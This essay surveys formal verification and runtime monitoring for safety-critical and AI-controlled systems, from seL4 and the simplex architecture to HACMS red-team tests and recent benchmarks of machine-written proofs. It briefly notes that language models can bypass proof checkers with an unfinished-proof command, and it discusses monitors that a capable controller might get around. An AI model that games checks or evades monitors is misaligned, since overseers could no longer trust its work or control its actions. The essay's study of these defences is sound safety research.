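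Understanding of neural networks has advanced separately from proofs about them. In 2013 Muehlhauser could point to little work on understanding them. One of his footnotes mentions Andrew Ng's method of finding the input that most strongly activates a given neuron, which shows roughly what the neuron responds to. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used a later form of the networks in Ng's example to pick out millions of patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Many of the patterns matched concepts that people recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening a pattern changed what the model wrote. Rodvold's statement that inspection yields little explicit information therefore now needs qualification. Since the weights were just as readable before this work, the results also suggest an answer to Muehlhauser's question about interfaces, which is that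 a good part of a system's transparency depends on the tools people use to inspect it. But the researchers believed that they had found only a small share of the concepts in the model, and knowing what some patterns seem to mean doesn't prove anything about how the model will behave on untried inputs.

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on how often each one answers correctly. Trying every input gives an exact figure but becomes impossible as the inputs grow. They used their understanding of how the networks work to write shorter proofs, and found that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. That supports the 2013 view that understanding a system makes it easier to verify, at least for very small networks. Their main difficulty was that each part of a network they could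 not explain contributed a small error, and in a short proof those errors added up.

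## Gerwin Klein on what it took to verify a kernel

Muehlhauser took seL4, a kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA, as his model for the verified core of an AI. Gerwin Klein's team there finished the proof in July 2009, and MIRI published Muehlhauser's exchange with Klein on 11 February 2014. The team had recorded how much effort each part of the work took, so Klein's views on larger systems can be tested against those figures.

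### What seL4 does and what the team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake anywhere in it can corrupt everything else on the machine. Linux keeps device drivers, file systems and network code inside its kernel, which had a few million lines of code when Klein spoke to MIRI. A microkernel contains only the code that needs privileged access. seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of C. It schedules programs, divides up memory, handles interrupts and passes messages. Everything else runs outside the kernel as ordinary programs, which can include a complete copy of Linux.

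The outside programs may be full of errors, so the kernel has to stop them from damaging each other. It uses capabilities, which are tokens that allow the holder to do something to a particular object, such as write to a page of memory. The kernel refuses a request from a program that lacks the right capability.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved functional correctness, meaning that in every possible situation the C code does only what the specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop or lets a malformed request take it over. These guarantees depend on the team's assumptions that the compiler, hardware, cache management and 600 lines of hand-written assembly code were correct. The team also did not verify the code that starts the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500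 of the 8,700 lines of C.

Five years later the list of assumptions was shorter. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. The proof applied to a build with less optimisation than usual, which typically ran 15–25% slower. For the normal build, their tool matched 214 of 266 functions.

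They still had to trust the hardware. One of their own development boards frequently raised interrupts that the kernel had switched off, which was impossible in the formal model. An engineer who relied on the model alone would have deleted the code that handles such interrupts.

### Refinement on a small example

The team used a method called refinement. They wrote a simple description of the kernel and proved that the detailed program does only what the description allows.

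For example, suppose a kernel hands out blocks of memory. The abstract specification treats the free blocks as a set. When a program requests memory, the kernel takes any block from the set and records the program as its owner. When the program returns the block, the kernel clears the owner and puts the block back in the set. The C code keeps the free blocks in array entries a[0] to a[n−1], where n is a counter. To serve a request, the code lowers n by one and hands out a[n]. To take a block back, it stores the block in a[n] and raises n by one.

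The proof starts by stating that the two descriptions correspond when the set contains exactly the blocks a[0] to a[n−1]. It then has to show that if they correspond before an operation, the code takes a step that the specification allows and they still correspond afterwards. When a program requests memory, the code hands out the last block in the array. That block is in the set, so the specification allows the choice. The set then loses that block and the array loses its last entry, so they still correspond unless the same block also appeared earlier in the array.

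The proof therefore also needs the fact that the array never lists a block twice. A fact that always stays true is called an invariant. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve this invariant, including those unrelated to memory requests, because any of them might overwrite the array by mistake.

Security is now easy to prove. Suppose the requirement is that two programs never own the same block. In the abstract specification, free blocks have no owner, the kernel gives out only free blocks, and a returned block loses its owner, so no block can have two owners. Since the code does only what the specification allows, the requirement also holds for the code, without any further reasoning about the array.

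The real proof has another layer between the abstract specification and the C code, an executable specification that Klein and colleagues generated automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. They needed about 110,000 lines of proof to connect the abstract specification to the executable one, and 55,000 more to connect the executable one to the C code. With libraries and generated proofs, the total was 200,000 lines, all checked by the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. Proving more than 150 invariants took about 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications.

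### What the proof cost

The table gives the effort that Klein and colleagues reported in 2014.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving seL4 correct | 11 |
| Matching the machine code to the C | 2 |
| Proving integrity | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality | 3.4 |

Integrity means that a program cannot change anything it has no permission to change. Klein told MIRI that proving it had taken a twentieth of the effort of the original code verification, because the team could work on the abstract specification without looking at the C code. The table is roughly consistent with this, since the 11 person-years spent on code verification are about 18 times the effort that went into integrity.

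But confidentiality was harder to prove than integrity. Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn what it has no permission to read, and proving it took almost a third as long as the correctness proof. In the memory example, the specification lets the kernel hand out any free block, but the code always hands out the one that was returned last. A program that asks for memory can therefore learn something about what another program has just returned, even though the code obeys the specification. To rule out such leaks in seL4, the team had to rewrite the abstract specification so that it left no choices open, and then repair the existing proofs. That took 18.5 person-months, nearly as long as the 20.4 they spent on the confidentiality proof itself.

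The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. The team compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. That level requires less than the team had proved. (Their 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they later called an embarrassing typo.) They expected a second kernel to take eight person-years including the proof, about twice the standard estimate for a kernel with no guarantees.

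Student projects and a port of seL4 to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. But when the team added a new kind of single-use capability, they changed less than 5% of the code and needed about a person-year to repair the proof, because the new capabilities broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. This is a discouraging precedent for a system that rewrites itself, since the effort of re-proving it would depend less on how much it changes than on how many invariants it breaks.

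### Designing for the proof

In an exchange published by MIRI, Muehlhauser asked Klein whether anyone was likely to verify a program of seL4's size that had not been designed for verification. Klein said this was unlikely at the time and undesirable in any case. He had heard it called "post-mortem verification" and agreed with the sentiment, since engineers can do little about a serious problem they find when everything else is finished. Planning for a proof from the start leads them to choose designs in which it is obvious why the system works, and he thought these designs were also better and more elegant.

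seL4 contains several such choices. Most requests to the kernel go through a checking phase, which changes nothing, and then an execution phase, which cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. Interrupts stay switched off except at a few chosen points, where the code checks whether one is waiting. The verified version runs on only one processor core, because programs that run in parallel are much harder to reason about.

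The team could also change the C code when a proof became awkward, and they made 54 such changes during the verification. Someone verifying a finished product for its manufacturer may not have that freedom.

A failed project supports Klein's view. According to Klein and colleagues, a German-led effort called Verisoft XT tried to prove the correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine). The researchers eventually abandoned that proof and demonstrated their techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor instead. This is weak evidence about the effect of design alone, because the program and the team were also different, but nobody has verified the same kernel both ways.

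Designing a system for proof need not make it slow. The Verisoft project had accepted a slowdown of about a hundredfold in its earlier verified kernel, but seL4 needed only 224 processor cycles to pass a message in 2009, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code. The proof did not yet cover the fast code path used for this, and verifying it later took five person-months.

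Klein thought that verifying code not designed for it might become realistic in another 5 to 10 years (2019 to 2024). In 2021 Shih-Wei Li and colleagues at Columbia University proved that a version of KVM, the widely used hypervisor built into Linux, protects the data of the systems it runs. They first reorganised KVM, moving the code that provides this protection into a small core and leaving the rest untrusted. The proof came within Klein's period, but it fits his advice better than his forecast because the researchers redesigned the part they needed to verify.

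### Transparency at scale

Muehlhauser also asked Klein the question from his own 2013 post about how transparency changes with scale. If engineers verified a program 10,000 times the size of seL4, would they find it more or less transparent than a Bayesian network of comparable complexity?

Klein did not make the comparison. He suggested that what Muehlhauser called transparency is closely related to complexity, which tends to grow with scale, and that engineers already have ways of dealing with complexity. Abstraction hides the details of a part behind a simpler description. His example was the London Underground map, which lets a passenger cross the city without knowing where the tracks bend. Modularity divides a system into parts, and an explicit architecture specifies which parts can affect each other. If two parts are unconnected and the kernel enforces the separation, engineers can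 verify each one on its own.

Architecture can also make a particular property easy to prove. Klein described a device that keeps a log that only the logging component may write to. In a conventional design, someone would have to prove that every other program able to write files never writes to the log, or else verify the access controls of a complicated file system. Klein would put a small filter between the file system and the programs that write to it. The filter blocks their requests to write to the log and passes on all others. It is easy to write and to prove correct, and it reduces speed only slightly.

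The proof about the filter is useful only if every request goes through the filter, which is why Klein wanted a verified kernel underneath. Many file systems also let a program give a file a second name and write to it under that name, so the filter has to recognise the log under any name, and the specification of "a request to write to the log" has to cover them all.

When those conditions are met, the log is safe from the other programs, even if one of them is a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody understands. This is a better answer to the problem of opaque AI than anything in Muehlhauser's post, but it only works for properties that depend on which component has access to what. It can't ensure, for example, that a filter catches lies in emails an AI system is allowed to send.

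Klein's methods are harder to apply inside a neural network. Engineers choose a kernel's modules and the connections between them, whereas training produces whatever structure a network has within its layers, and nothing forces that structure to have clean boundaries. Klein said that everything that makes a system easier for people to think about will help to verify it. That may well be true, although Pulina and Tacchella's proof about a small network did not depend on people understanding its structure.

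### Behaviour that nobody expects

Klein was much less hopeful about systems that work out their own behaviour. Muehlhauser had quoted an older argument that robots in unpredictable places would need to make real decisions. Klein said in MIRI's interview that builders of autonomous vehicles deal with whole classes of problems so that they don't have to predict everything. A self-driving car only needs to detect an obstacle and react, without knowing whether it is an animal, debris or a child. Engineers can also use the simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller takes over when a complex one fails.

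But if a system can have "truly unexpected behaviour", he said, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe", because you do not know what it will do. He thought people would have to deal with such a system more like another person than like a machine.

The conclusion does not follow if "unexpected" means that nobody can predict which action the system will take. Verifying safety means proving that every action the system could ever take is safe, which doesn't require knowing which one comes next. Nobody can predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than any human, but a programmer who makes it choose only from a list of legal moves can prove that it never makes an illegal one.

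In Klein's own work, the integrity proof for seL4 covers every program that could run on the kernel, including programs nobody has written yet. Earlier in the interview, he also mentioned that the Firewire protocol, which connects devices to computers, effectively makes some choices at random, and that engineers can still make definite claims about how it behaves.

If "unexpected" instead means that nobody can prove a bound on the system's actions that excludes the unsafe ones, Klein's conclusion is valid but almost trivial. A proof of safety would itself be a proof of such a bound, so he would only be saying that a system is unverifiable if nobody can verify it. His remarks about classes of obstacles suggest that he had bounds in mind, but the reason he gave, that you don't know what the system will do, sounds more like a point about prediction.

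Even on this reading, the system might be safe without anyone being able to prove it. The summary at the top of MIRI's page goes further than Klein did by saying that you "couldn't make it safe".

For advanced AI, then, the question is whether a useful system can have a provable bound of the right kind. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general procedure can decide this for every program, but engineers only have to prove things about the program they choose to build. The harder problem is to find a bound that is both provable and relevant. For example, it is easy to prove that a chatbot's answers never exceed a certain number of characters. That bounds everything the chatbot can do, but it doesn't rule out harm, because harm depends on what people do after reading the answers. To prove a relevant bound, someone would first have to define which answers are safe.

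If people dealt with AI systems as they deal with each other, they could still set bounds on what the systems do. A bank, for example, cannot predict what each clerk will do, so it limits how much money a clerk can move without a second signature.

Klein thought a system that reasons for itself could still be safe if engineers could show that its reasoning was sound and could explore what that reasoning implied in the situations they expected it to meet. Soundness means that true premises never lead to false conclusions, which is not enough by itself. A robot that has to keep a floor dry might correctly reason that it should shut off the building's water supply, including the fire sprinklers. Engineers would discover this only if they thought to explore what the robot would do in a fire.

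Klein also pointed out that automated reasoning is computationally hard, and said that programs doing their own reasoning were still closer to science fiction than reality. That judgment is now out of date, because language models that reason at length before they act are in ordinary use. But they do not meet his first condition, because they reason in text that follows no fixed rules anyone could prove sound.

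A designer could get round this by letting a system reason by any method but act only on conclusions that come with a proof, which a small verified program checks. The checker, rather than the reasoning, would then have to be sound. Someone would still have to state formally what must be true before the system may act, and the AI would have to be able to produce the proofs.

### Two forecasts about automated proof

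According to Trustworthy Systems, after some early enthusiasm around 1980, full verification of real programs seemed, like controlled fusion power, to be about thirty years away. By 2014 the seL4 team had done it once and wanted to make it cheap. Klein and colleagues wrote that if they could halve the cost of verification, verified software could compete with any other software on cost, at least at seL4's scale. They were optimistic that more automation would achieve this in the near future. Klein told Muehlhauser that his group had seen some initial success in generating both code and proofs from specifications, which could make high-assurance systems dramatically cheaper if it worked on a larger scale.

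Josef Urban, then a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, offered more precise forecasts. In MIRI's *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (2013), he describes programs that search for proofs and learn from the ones they find. As such a program collects proofs, it gets better at choosing which earlier theorems might help with a new one, so it can prove more in the next round.

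His main example was Flyspeck, a project to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. It had taken about 20 person-years, about the same as the correctness proof of seL4. Urban and his colleagues had shown that automated provers could prove about 47% of Flyspeck's 14,000 small lemmas. He warned that each lemma was fairly easy to prove from others already in the library, and that people still had to state the lemmas formally.

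Urban predicted that in 20 years automated provers would handle 80% of the Flyspeck lemmas and 80% of Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics on which provers then managed 40%. Both predictions assumed the same hardware and the same versions of the libraries. In 2023 Jan Jakubův, Urban and colleagues reported about 60% for Mizar, which is half of the predicted gain in about half the time, although the hardware condition makes an exact comparison difficult.

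He also expected computers to be able to turn most mathematics textbooks into formal statements and proofs within 20 years. For verifying software, he thought the main obstacle was the provers' weak reasoning. He suspected that code was less diverse than mathematics, so researchers might get quite far with fewer hand-made techniques. Progress since then has come mostly from large language models, which are general-purpose systems that neither Urban nor Klein mentioned.

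### Machine-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested the kind of automation Klein hoped for. They use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In one task, the model has to write a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones, and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. A proof checker either accepts the model's program and proof or returns error messages. In most tasks the model had five attempts.

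The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Dafny and Verus an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the author has to supply more of the steps.

An easier test, DafnyBench, gives the model a finished Dafny program and its specification but removes the hints that the solver needs, such as invariants. The model has to restore enough of them for the solver to verify the program. *A benchmark for vericoding* reports that success on this task rose from 68% to 96% in a year. A later thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), explains that 96% is the share solved by at least one of the models, and that the best single model reached about 89%.

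seL4 itself has also become a test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model, with seven billion parameters, on about 200,000 explained steps from the seL4 proofs. They then gave it 660 other theorems from the project, each with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, and Isabelle checked its proofs.

| Test | What the model receives | Solved |
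|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, best single model | program and specification | 89% |
| Vericoding in Dafny | specification | 82% |
| Vericoding in Verus | specification | 44% |
| Vericoding in Lean | specification | 27% |
| Theorems from seL4 | theorem, definitions and earlier lemmas | 52% |

An earlier attempt on seL4 with GPT-4 had reached 27% on a different set of 340 theorems, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of progress. Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training data, but the seL4 proofs are public, and the general model they started from may have been trained on them.

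The vericoding results are from September 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The seL4 result is a poor guide to what the largest models can do, because it comes from a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, which its developers wanted for cost and security. Size and lengthy reasoning are not always enough, though. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that two reasoning models each failed to prove after about a minute of reasoning. Both identified the project but misapplied a proof command specific to it. The proposed remedy is to run each step in Isabelle as the model generates it and discard steps that lead to a counterexample.

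The output of automatic provers also needs checking. Lean has a command that lets an author leave a proof unfinished, and a language model can use it to get past the checker. Bursuc and colleagues screened for this and for other ways of cheating that they noticed during their experiments. They also inspected a sample of their specifications by hand and found that a few had trivial solutions.

### Which costs fell

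Proving an already stated lemma now takes much less human work. A model can prove about half of a large sample of lemmas from seL4, where experts once did nearly all the proving by hand. This probably saves less than half of the person-years, because the lemmas a model fails on are likely to be the ones that took the experts longest. Writing a short verified program also takes less work now, at least in Dafny.

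Deciding what to prove is a separate problem. The lemmas in the seL4 test come from a proof that people had already organised, and the model receives the definitions and earlier results it needs. Urban made the same caveat about Flyspeck. Klein's team had to discover their 150 invariants as they went, and some properties they had hoped to prove turned out to be false. In DafnyBench, models do have to supply missing invariants, but for small, separate programs. Most vericoding tasks involve a single function, whereas an invariant in seL4 must still hold after every kernel operation. Good results on these tests therefore don't show whether automation will achieve the tenfold increase in scale that Klein wanted next.

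The assumptions about hardware have not become easier to check, because a language model's reasoning cannot reveal that a particular board raises interrupts it should not.

The abstract specification of seL4 took four person-months, less than 2% of the effort that went into the correctness proof, because operating-system experts already knew what a microkernel should do. The recent progress has therefore reduced the part of verifying a kernel that used to take the most effort. For an AI system that talks to people or acts on their behalf, the specification could easily take more work than the proof, since nobody can yet write down in four months, or perhaps at all, what such a system should do.

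## Kathleen Fisher on verifying a monitor instead of the intelligent system

Even when nobody can specify everything an AI system should do, engineers may be able to specify a few things that the machine it controls must never do. Kathleen Fisher, the DARPA programme manager, took this approach when Muehlhauser asked her about a complaint from 2000. Ken Frith had written to a mailing list on safety-critical systems that "the thought of having to apply formal proofs to intelligent systems leaves me cold", and had asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for something that changes itself through continuous learning.

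In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, Harper replied at length to Frith's complaint. He also repeated the advice that Frith and three others had worked out for builders who had to put AI into a safety-critical system immediately. The builders should redesign the system to work without the AI. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, and if that was impossible, they should withdraw from the project.

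In the exchange MIRI published, Fisher extended the idea of the interlock to a general design, the simplex architecture. The intelligent system runs the machine while a monitor checks that it stays within a safety envelope, a range of conditions that engineers know to be safe. If the machine looks likely to leave the envelope, switching code hands control to a basic system. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switching code and the basic system, not the intelligent system. Fisher thought verifying these smaller pieces was within reach of the technology of the time.

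### A learned controller and a tank

Suppose a learned controller fills a 100-litre tank through a pipe that lets in at most 3 litres a second. A monitor reads the level every 2 seconds. The fallback is a shut-off valve that takes 1 second to close. The safety property is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres.

If the monitor leaves the controller in charge, up to 6 litres can flow in before the next reading, and up to 3 more during the second the valve takes to close. The monitor must therefore switch at 91 litres to leave room for another 9.

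The proof that this works is by induction. Suppose the tank holds at most 97 litres at some reading. Closing the valve can still prevent an overflow, because at most 3 litres will enter while it closes. If the level is above 91, the monitor closes the valve and the level ends at 100 or less. If it is 91 or below, the controller continues for 2 seconds and adds at most 6 litres, so the next reading is again at most 97. A tank that starts at 97 litres or less therefore never overflows. The same argument works for any system in which the monitor permits only steps after which the fallback can still keep the system safe.

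The switching point depends on the equipment:

| Change to the example | Monitor must switch at |
|---|---|
| None | 91 litres |
| The monitor reads the level every half second | 95.5 litres |
| The gauge may read 2 litres too low | 89 litres |
| The valve takes 3 seconds to close | 85 litres |
| The pipe lets in 5 litres a second | 85 litres |

The proof does not depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so it holds even if the controller is a neural network that keeps learning, a network that is replaced every day, or a person trying to make the tank overflow. This answers Frith's question for the overflow property, since nobody has to redo the proof when the controller changes. The proof does not show that the controller will fill the tank well, or that it will fill the tank at all.

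Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the architecture in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He later explained the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using the example of two sorting programs, a slow, verified one and a fast, unverified one. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person sorts the items in place of the fast program.

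It may be impossible to tell whether a command to a physical machine is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying it out. In the tank, this allows a more permissive monitor. Suppose the controller has to request a flow for the next 2 seconds, and a verified regulator enforces it. When the tank holds 94 litres, the monitor accepts a request for 1 litre a second because the valve can still prevent an overflow from the resulting 96 litres. It refuses a request for 3 litres a second because that would bring the tank to 100 litres.

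Sha also says engineers have to prove that the platform keeps faults in the complex component from corrupting the simple one, and that it runs the simple one on time. In the tank, a controller that could rewrite the monitor's program, or use up the processor time the monitor needs, would make the proof worthless. A verified kernel such as seL4 can prevent the rewriting, which is one reason Klein's work matters to Fisher's proposal.

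Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions the simpler controller can handle. Engineers trusted the 747's control laws because they had been in use for more than 25 years, so even the standard example of the architecture relies partly on operating experience.

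### Where the design stops working

The tank proof needs a fallback known to be safe, a boundary that instruments can measure, and a sound model of what can happen before the next check. Many tasks lack at least one of these.

Closing the valve is safe only if nobody needs the water. If the tank cools a furnace, running dry may be as dangerous as overflowing. Klein, who also recommended the design, suggested that a drone could fly home or land in a free spot. But he warned in MIRI's interview that the solution "doesn't work for everything", and called it a good first step. To land in a free spot, the drone has to find one, and a controller simple enough to verify may not recognise that a playground is an unsafe place to land.

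Sometimes no safe fallback is left. Harper discusses a Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993. By his account, air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind, so they landed too fast and at the wrong angle. The wings were still carrying part of the aircraft's weight, so the brakes did not engage until the load sensors on the wheels showed that it had settled. By then, too little runway remained. Harper thinks the braking logic was right, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. A monitor could have helped only by calling off the landing earlier, and it would have needed correct wind data to do that.

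Measuring the boundary can also be difficult. A self-driving car's monitor needs the positions of pedestrians, and if it gets them from learned software, it depends on a component that nobody has verified. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. But for much of what a general AI system might do, there is no instrument to measure the boundary. For example, none measures how badly a chatbot has misled someone or how close a manager's decision is to ruining a company.

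The limit of 3 litres a second comes from the pipe. No similar limit applies after an AI system publishes a program or sends a persuasive message, and nobody can reliably take either back, so the monitor would have to approve each one in advance. That works for sorted lists and formal proofs, because a simple program can check them, but not for political advice.

A general AI system could therefore have verified limits on some of its activities but not others. If it ran a warehouse, engineers could use this method to prove that its forklifts never exceed a certain speed near people, but not that it treats the staff fairly.

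Even where the method works, the machine may not do its job. A car that stops at every shadow, for example, may never hit anyone but won't reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly prevent collisions and similar local dangers, and it adds a check on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission.

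### The HACMS vehicles

Through Fisher's programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), DARPA wanted to develop technology for building vehicles and similar machines whose software is functionally correct and meets safety and security requirements. It planned to build the software from scratch and generate much of the code from formal specifications.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a programme of three 18-month phases that covered quadcopters, helicopters and cars. The team working on aircraft tried its methods on a small open-source quadcopter, and specialists then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A Red Team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles at the start and after each phase. They had the source code and design documents but no physical access. The researchers assumed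 that the hardware was correct.

At the start, the Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

In the first phase the researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software, using programming languages that rule out common kinds of error. They proved that the new quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. They also proved a liveness property, that every valid message reaching the quadcopter eventually affects the motors. A jammed message never reaches it, so the proof doesn't cover jamming. The Red Team had another six weeks to break in and could not.

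The second phase came closer to Fisher's proposal to Muehlhauser. The researchers added a camera program running on unverified Linux and used seL4 to separate it from the verified code. The Red Team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux part. In one test, they destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The Little Bird also flew with HACMS software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

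In the third phase, both aircraft received a monitor that overrides other behaviour to keep them inside a set area. The team proved that the Little Bird's monitor was functionally correct, as was the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. They then simulated a disloyal maintenance worker who installed malicious software, and a camera that arrived with malicious software on it. Neither could make the helicopter leave its area.

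These results are good evidence that engineers can contain an untrusted component when they know what they are protecting. The Red Team deliberately tried to cause damage, which is a harder test than a learned program's mistakes would be. But six weeks without a break-in do not prove that none is possible, and Fisher was reporting on a programme she had managed. The tests the paper describes also concerned attackers and programming errors, and none used a learned autopilot. A proof about the boundary monitor would still apply to such an autopilot, provided the aircraft could physically turn back in time.

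The programme also later qualified its clean-slate principle. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher compares the later method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Engineers put existing software inside a structure that protects the rest of the machine from it, and only the protective parts need to be designed for verification. This is a compromise between the two cultures Muehlhauser described, since most of the system can come from developers who never thought about verification.

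### Flight tests and learned controllers

NASA had already flown the kind of system Frith was worried about. Between 2006 and 2008, it tested neural networks that adapted an aircraft's controls during flight. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the results with faulty control surfaces ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional rolling oscillations triggered by the pilot's corrections. In 2009, NASA began a new project that put more weight on validating and verifying adaptive controls.

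Much of the later work has followed Fisher's approach and supervised the learned component instead of verifying it. Engineers now call this runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the simplex architecture for it, because complete verification of realistic learning systems is still infeasible. The architecture gives the learned controller authority only while the safety conditions hold.

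Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed recent flight test in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They built a filter called Guardrails for the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. The filter needs a model of the aircraft, a function that shows whether the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre, here a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre now. The current state counts as safe if that whole path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the backup can keep the aircraft safe. The corresponding states in the tank are the levels up to 97 litres.

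Guardrails blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the remaining safety margin, and β determines how early the filter intervenes. The backup has full control (λ = 1) when h is zero, a 37% share when βh is 1, and less than 1% when βh is 5. A theorem guarantees that an aircraft will always stay in a safe state if it starts in one and behaves like the model.

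The team flew 14 tests in September 2024. In one, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed a limit of 4 g, or four times the force of gravity. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

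Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. Their simplified model predicts no overshoot, so the small overshoot in the tests still shows how a correct theorem can fail to describe an aircraft exactly. An engineer who needed a strict limit of 4 g would have to set the filter lower, just as an inaccurate gauge lowers the switching point in the tank. The paper presents Guardrails as suitable for human and AI pilots, and the theorem applies equally to both. But a person flew all the tests, so they do not show which unusual combinations of commands an AI pilot might produce, or whether the simplified model would still be accurate enough for those commands.

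AI agents have since flown the same aircraft. In April 2026 they used live infrared data to direct it towards another aircraft, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous interceptions in eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says that a parallel programme tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but gives no results. Test pilots still fly on board and can disengage the AI if necessary (The Aviationist, 2026).

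Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, put a simplex architecture around a mobile-robot controller that had learned by imitating examples. The architecture kept the system safe even when they introduced faults. They also tried to reduce wasted capacity, which in the tank example is the 9 litres of reserve. A monitor can allow the learned controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the fallback, so they gave the robot several fallback controllers and had the system choose among them according to the circumstances.

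Civil aviation still has no finished standard for software of this kind. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. Its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing guidelines on machine learning in aircraft. *GURU* (2026) still describes the standard as in development. EUROCAE planned a report for mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on the gaps the standard leaves there. *GURU* extends the simplex architecture to AI agents that do engineering work, with a validated solver as the fallback. This is a promising use outside vehicle control, but it requires a trusted solver for the task.

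### Whether safety research keeps up

Muehlhauser asked Fisher whether research on capability was outpacing research on safety. She answered mainly about security and said that in general it was. One reason she gave was that securing a capability isn't interesting until somebody has shown that the capability is possible. The other was that companies treat security as a cost, because it only ensures that something works as it should, whereas a new capability can raise productivity or profits.

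The first reason explains why security research starts later, but not why it then progresses more slowly. The second better explains a widening gap, at least where customers will buy an unsafe product. It is weaker in civil aviation, where a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner without certification. Fisher and colleagues suggest in their paper on HACMS that verification might become a very good investment if software companies in some industries had to pay for the damage their errors cause.

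Fisher did not know how anyone could collect data on the question. She also doubted that total spending would settle it, because security research could receive more money and still fall behind if each advance cost more. Her answer is therefore an experienced manager's impression. The slow work on the aviation standard is consistent with that impression, but it is only one standard, and military test flights do not have to wait for civil certification.

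The simplex architecture makes the gap less important in some cases. A better tank controller doesn't need a better monitor, because the proof depends on the pipe, the valve and the gauge, not on the controller. This no longer holds if the controller becomes capable enough to get around the monitor, or if people give it tasks that have no known fallback.

Sandor Veres, who works on the control of autonomous robots at the University of Sheffield, also thought capability research was likely to outpace safety research. In MIRI's *Sandor Veres on autonomous agents*, he added that high capability makes an inappropriate response less likely, as long as the robot's decision-making is formally verifiable. A robot that understands its surroundings better will make fewer mistakes. But safety research has to make the decision-making verifiable, so his point is little reassurance if that research is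 behind.

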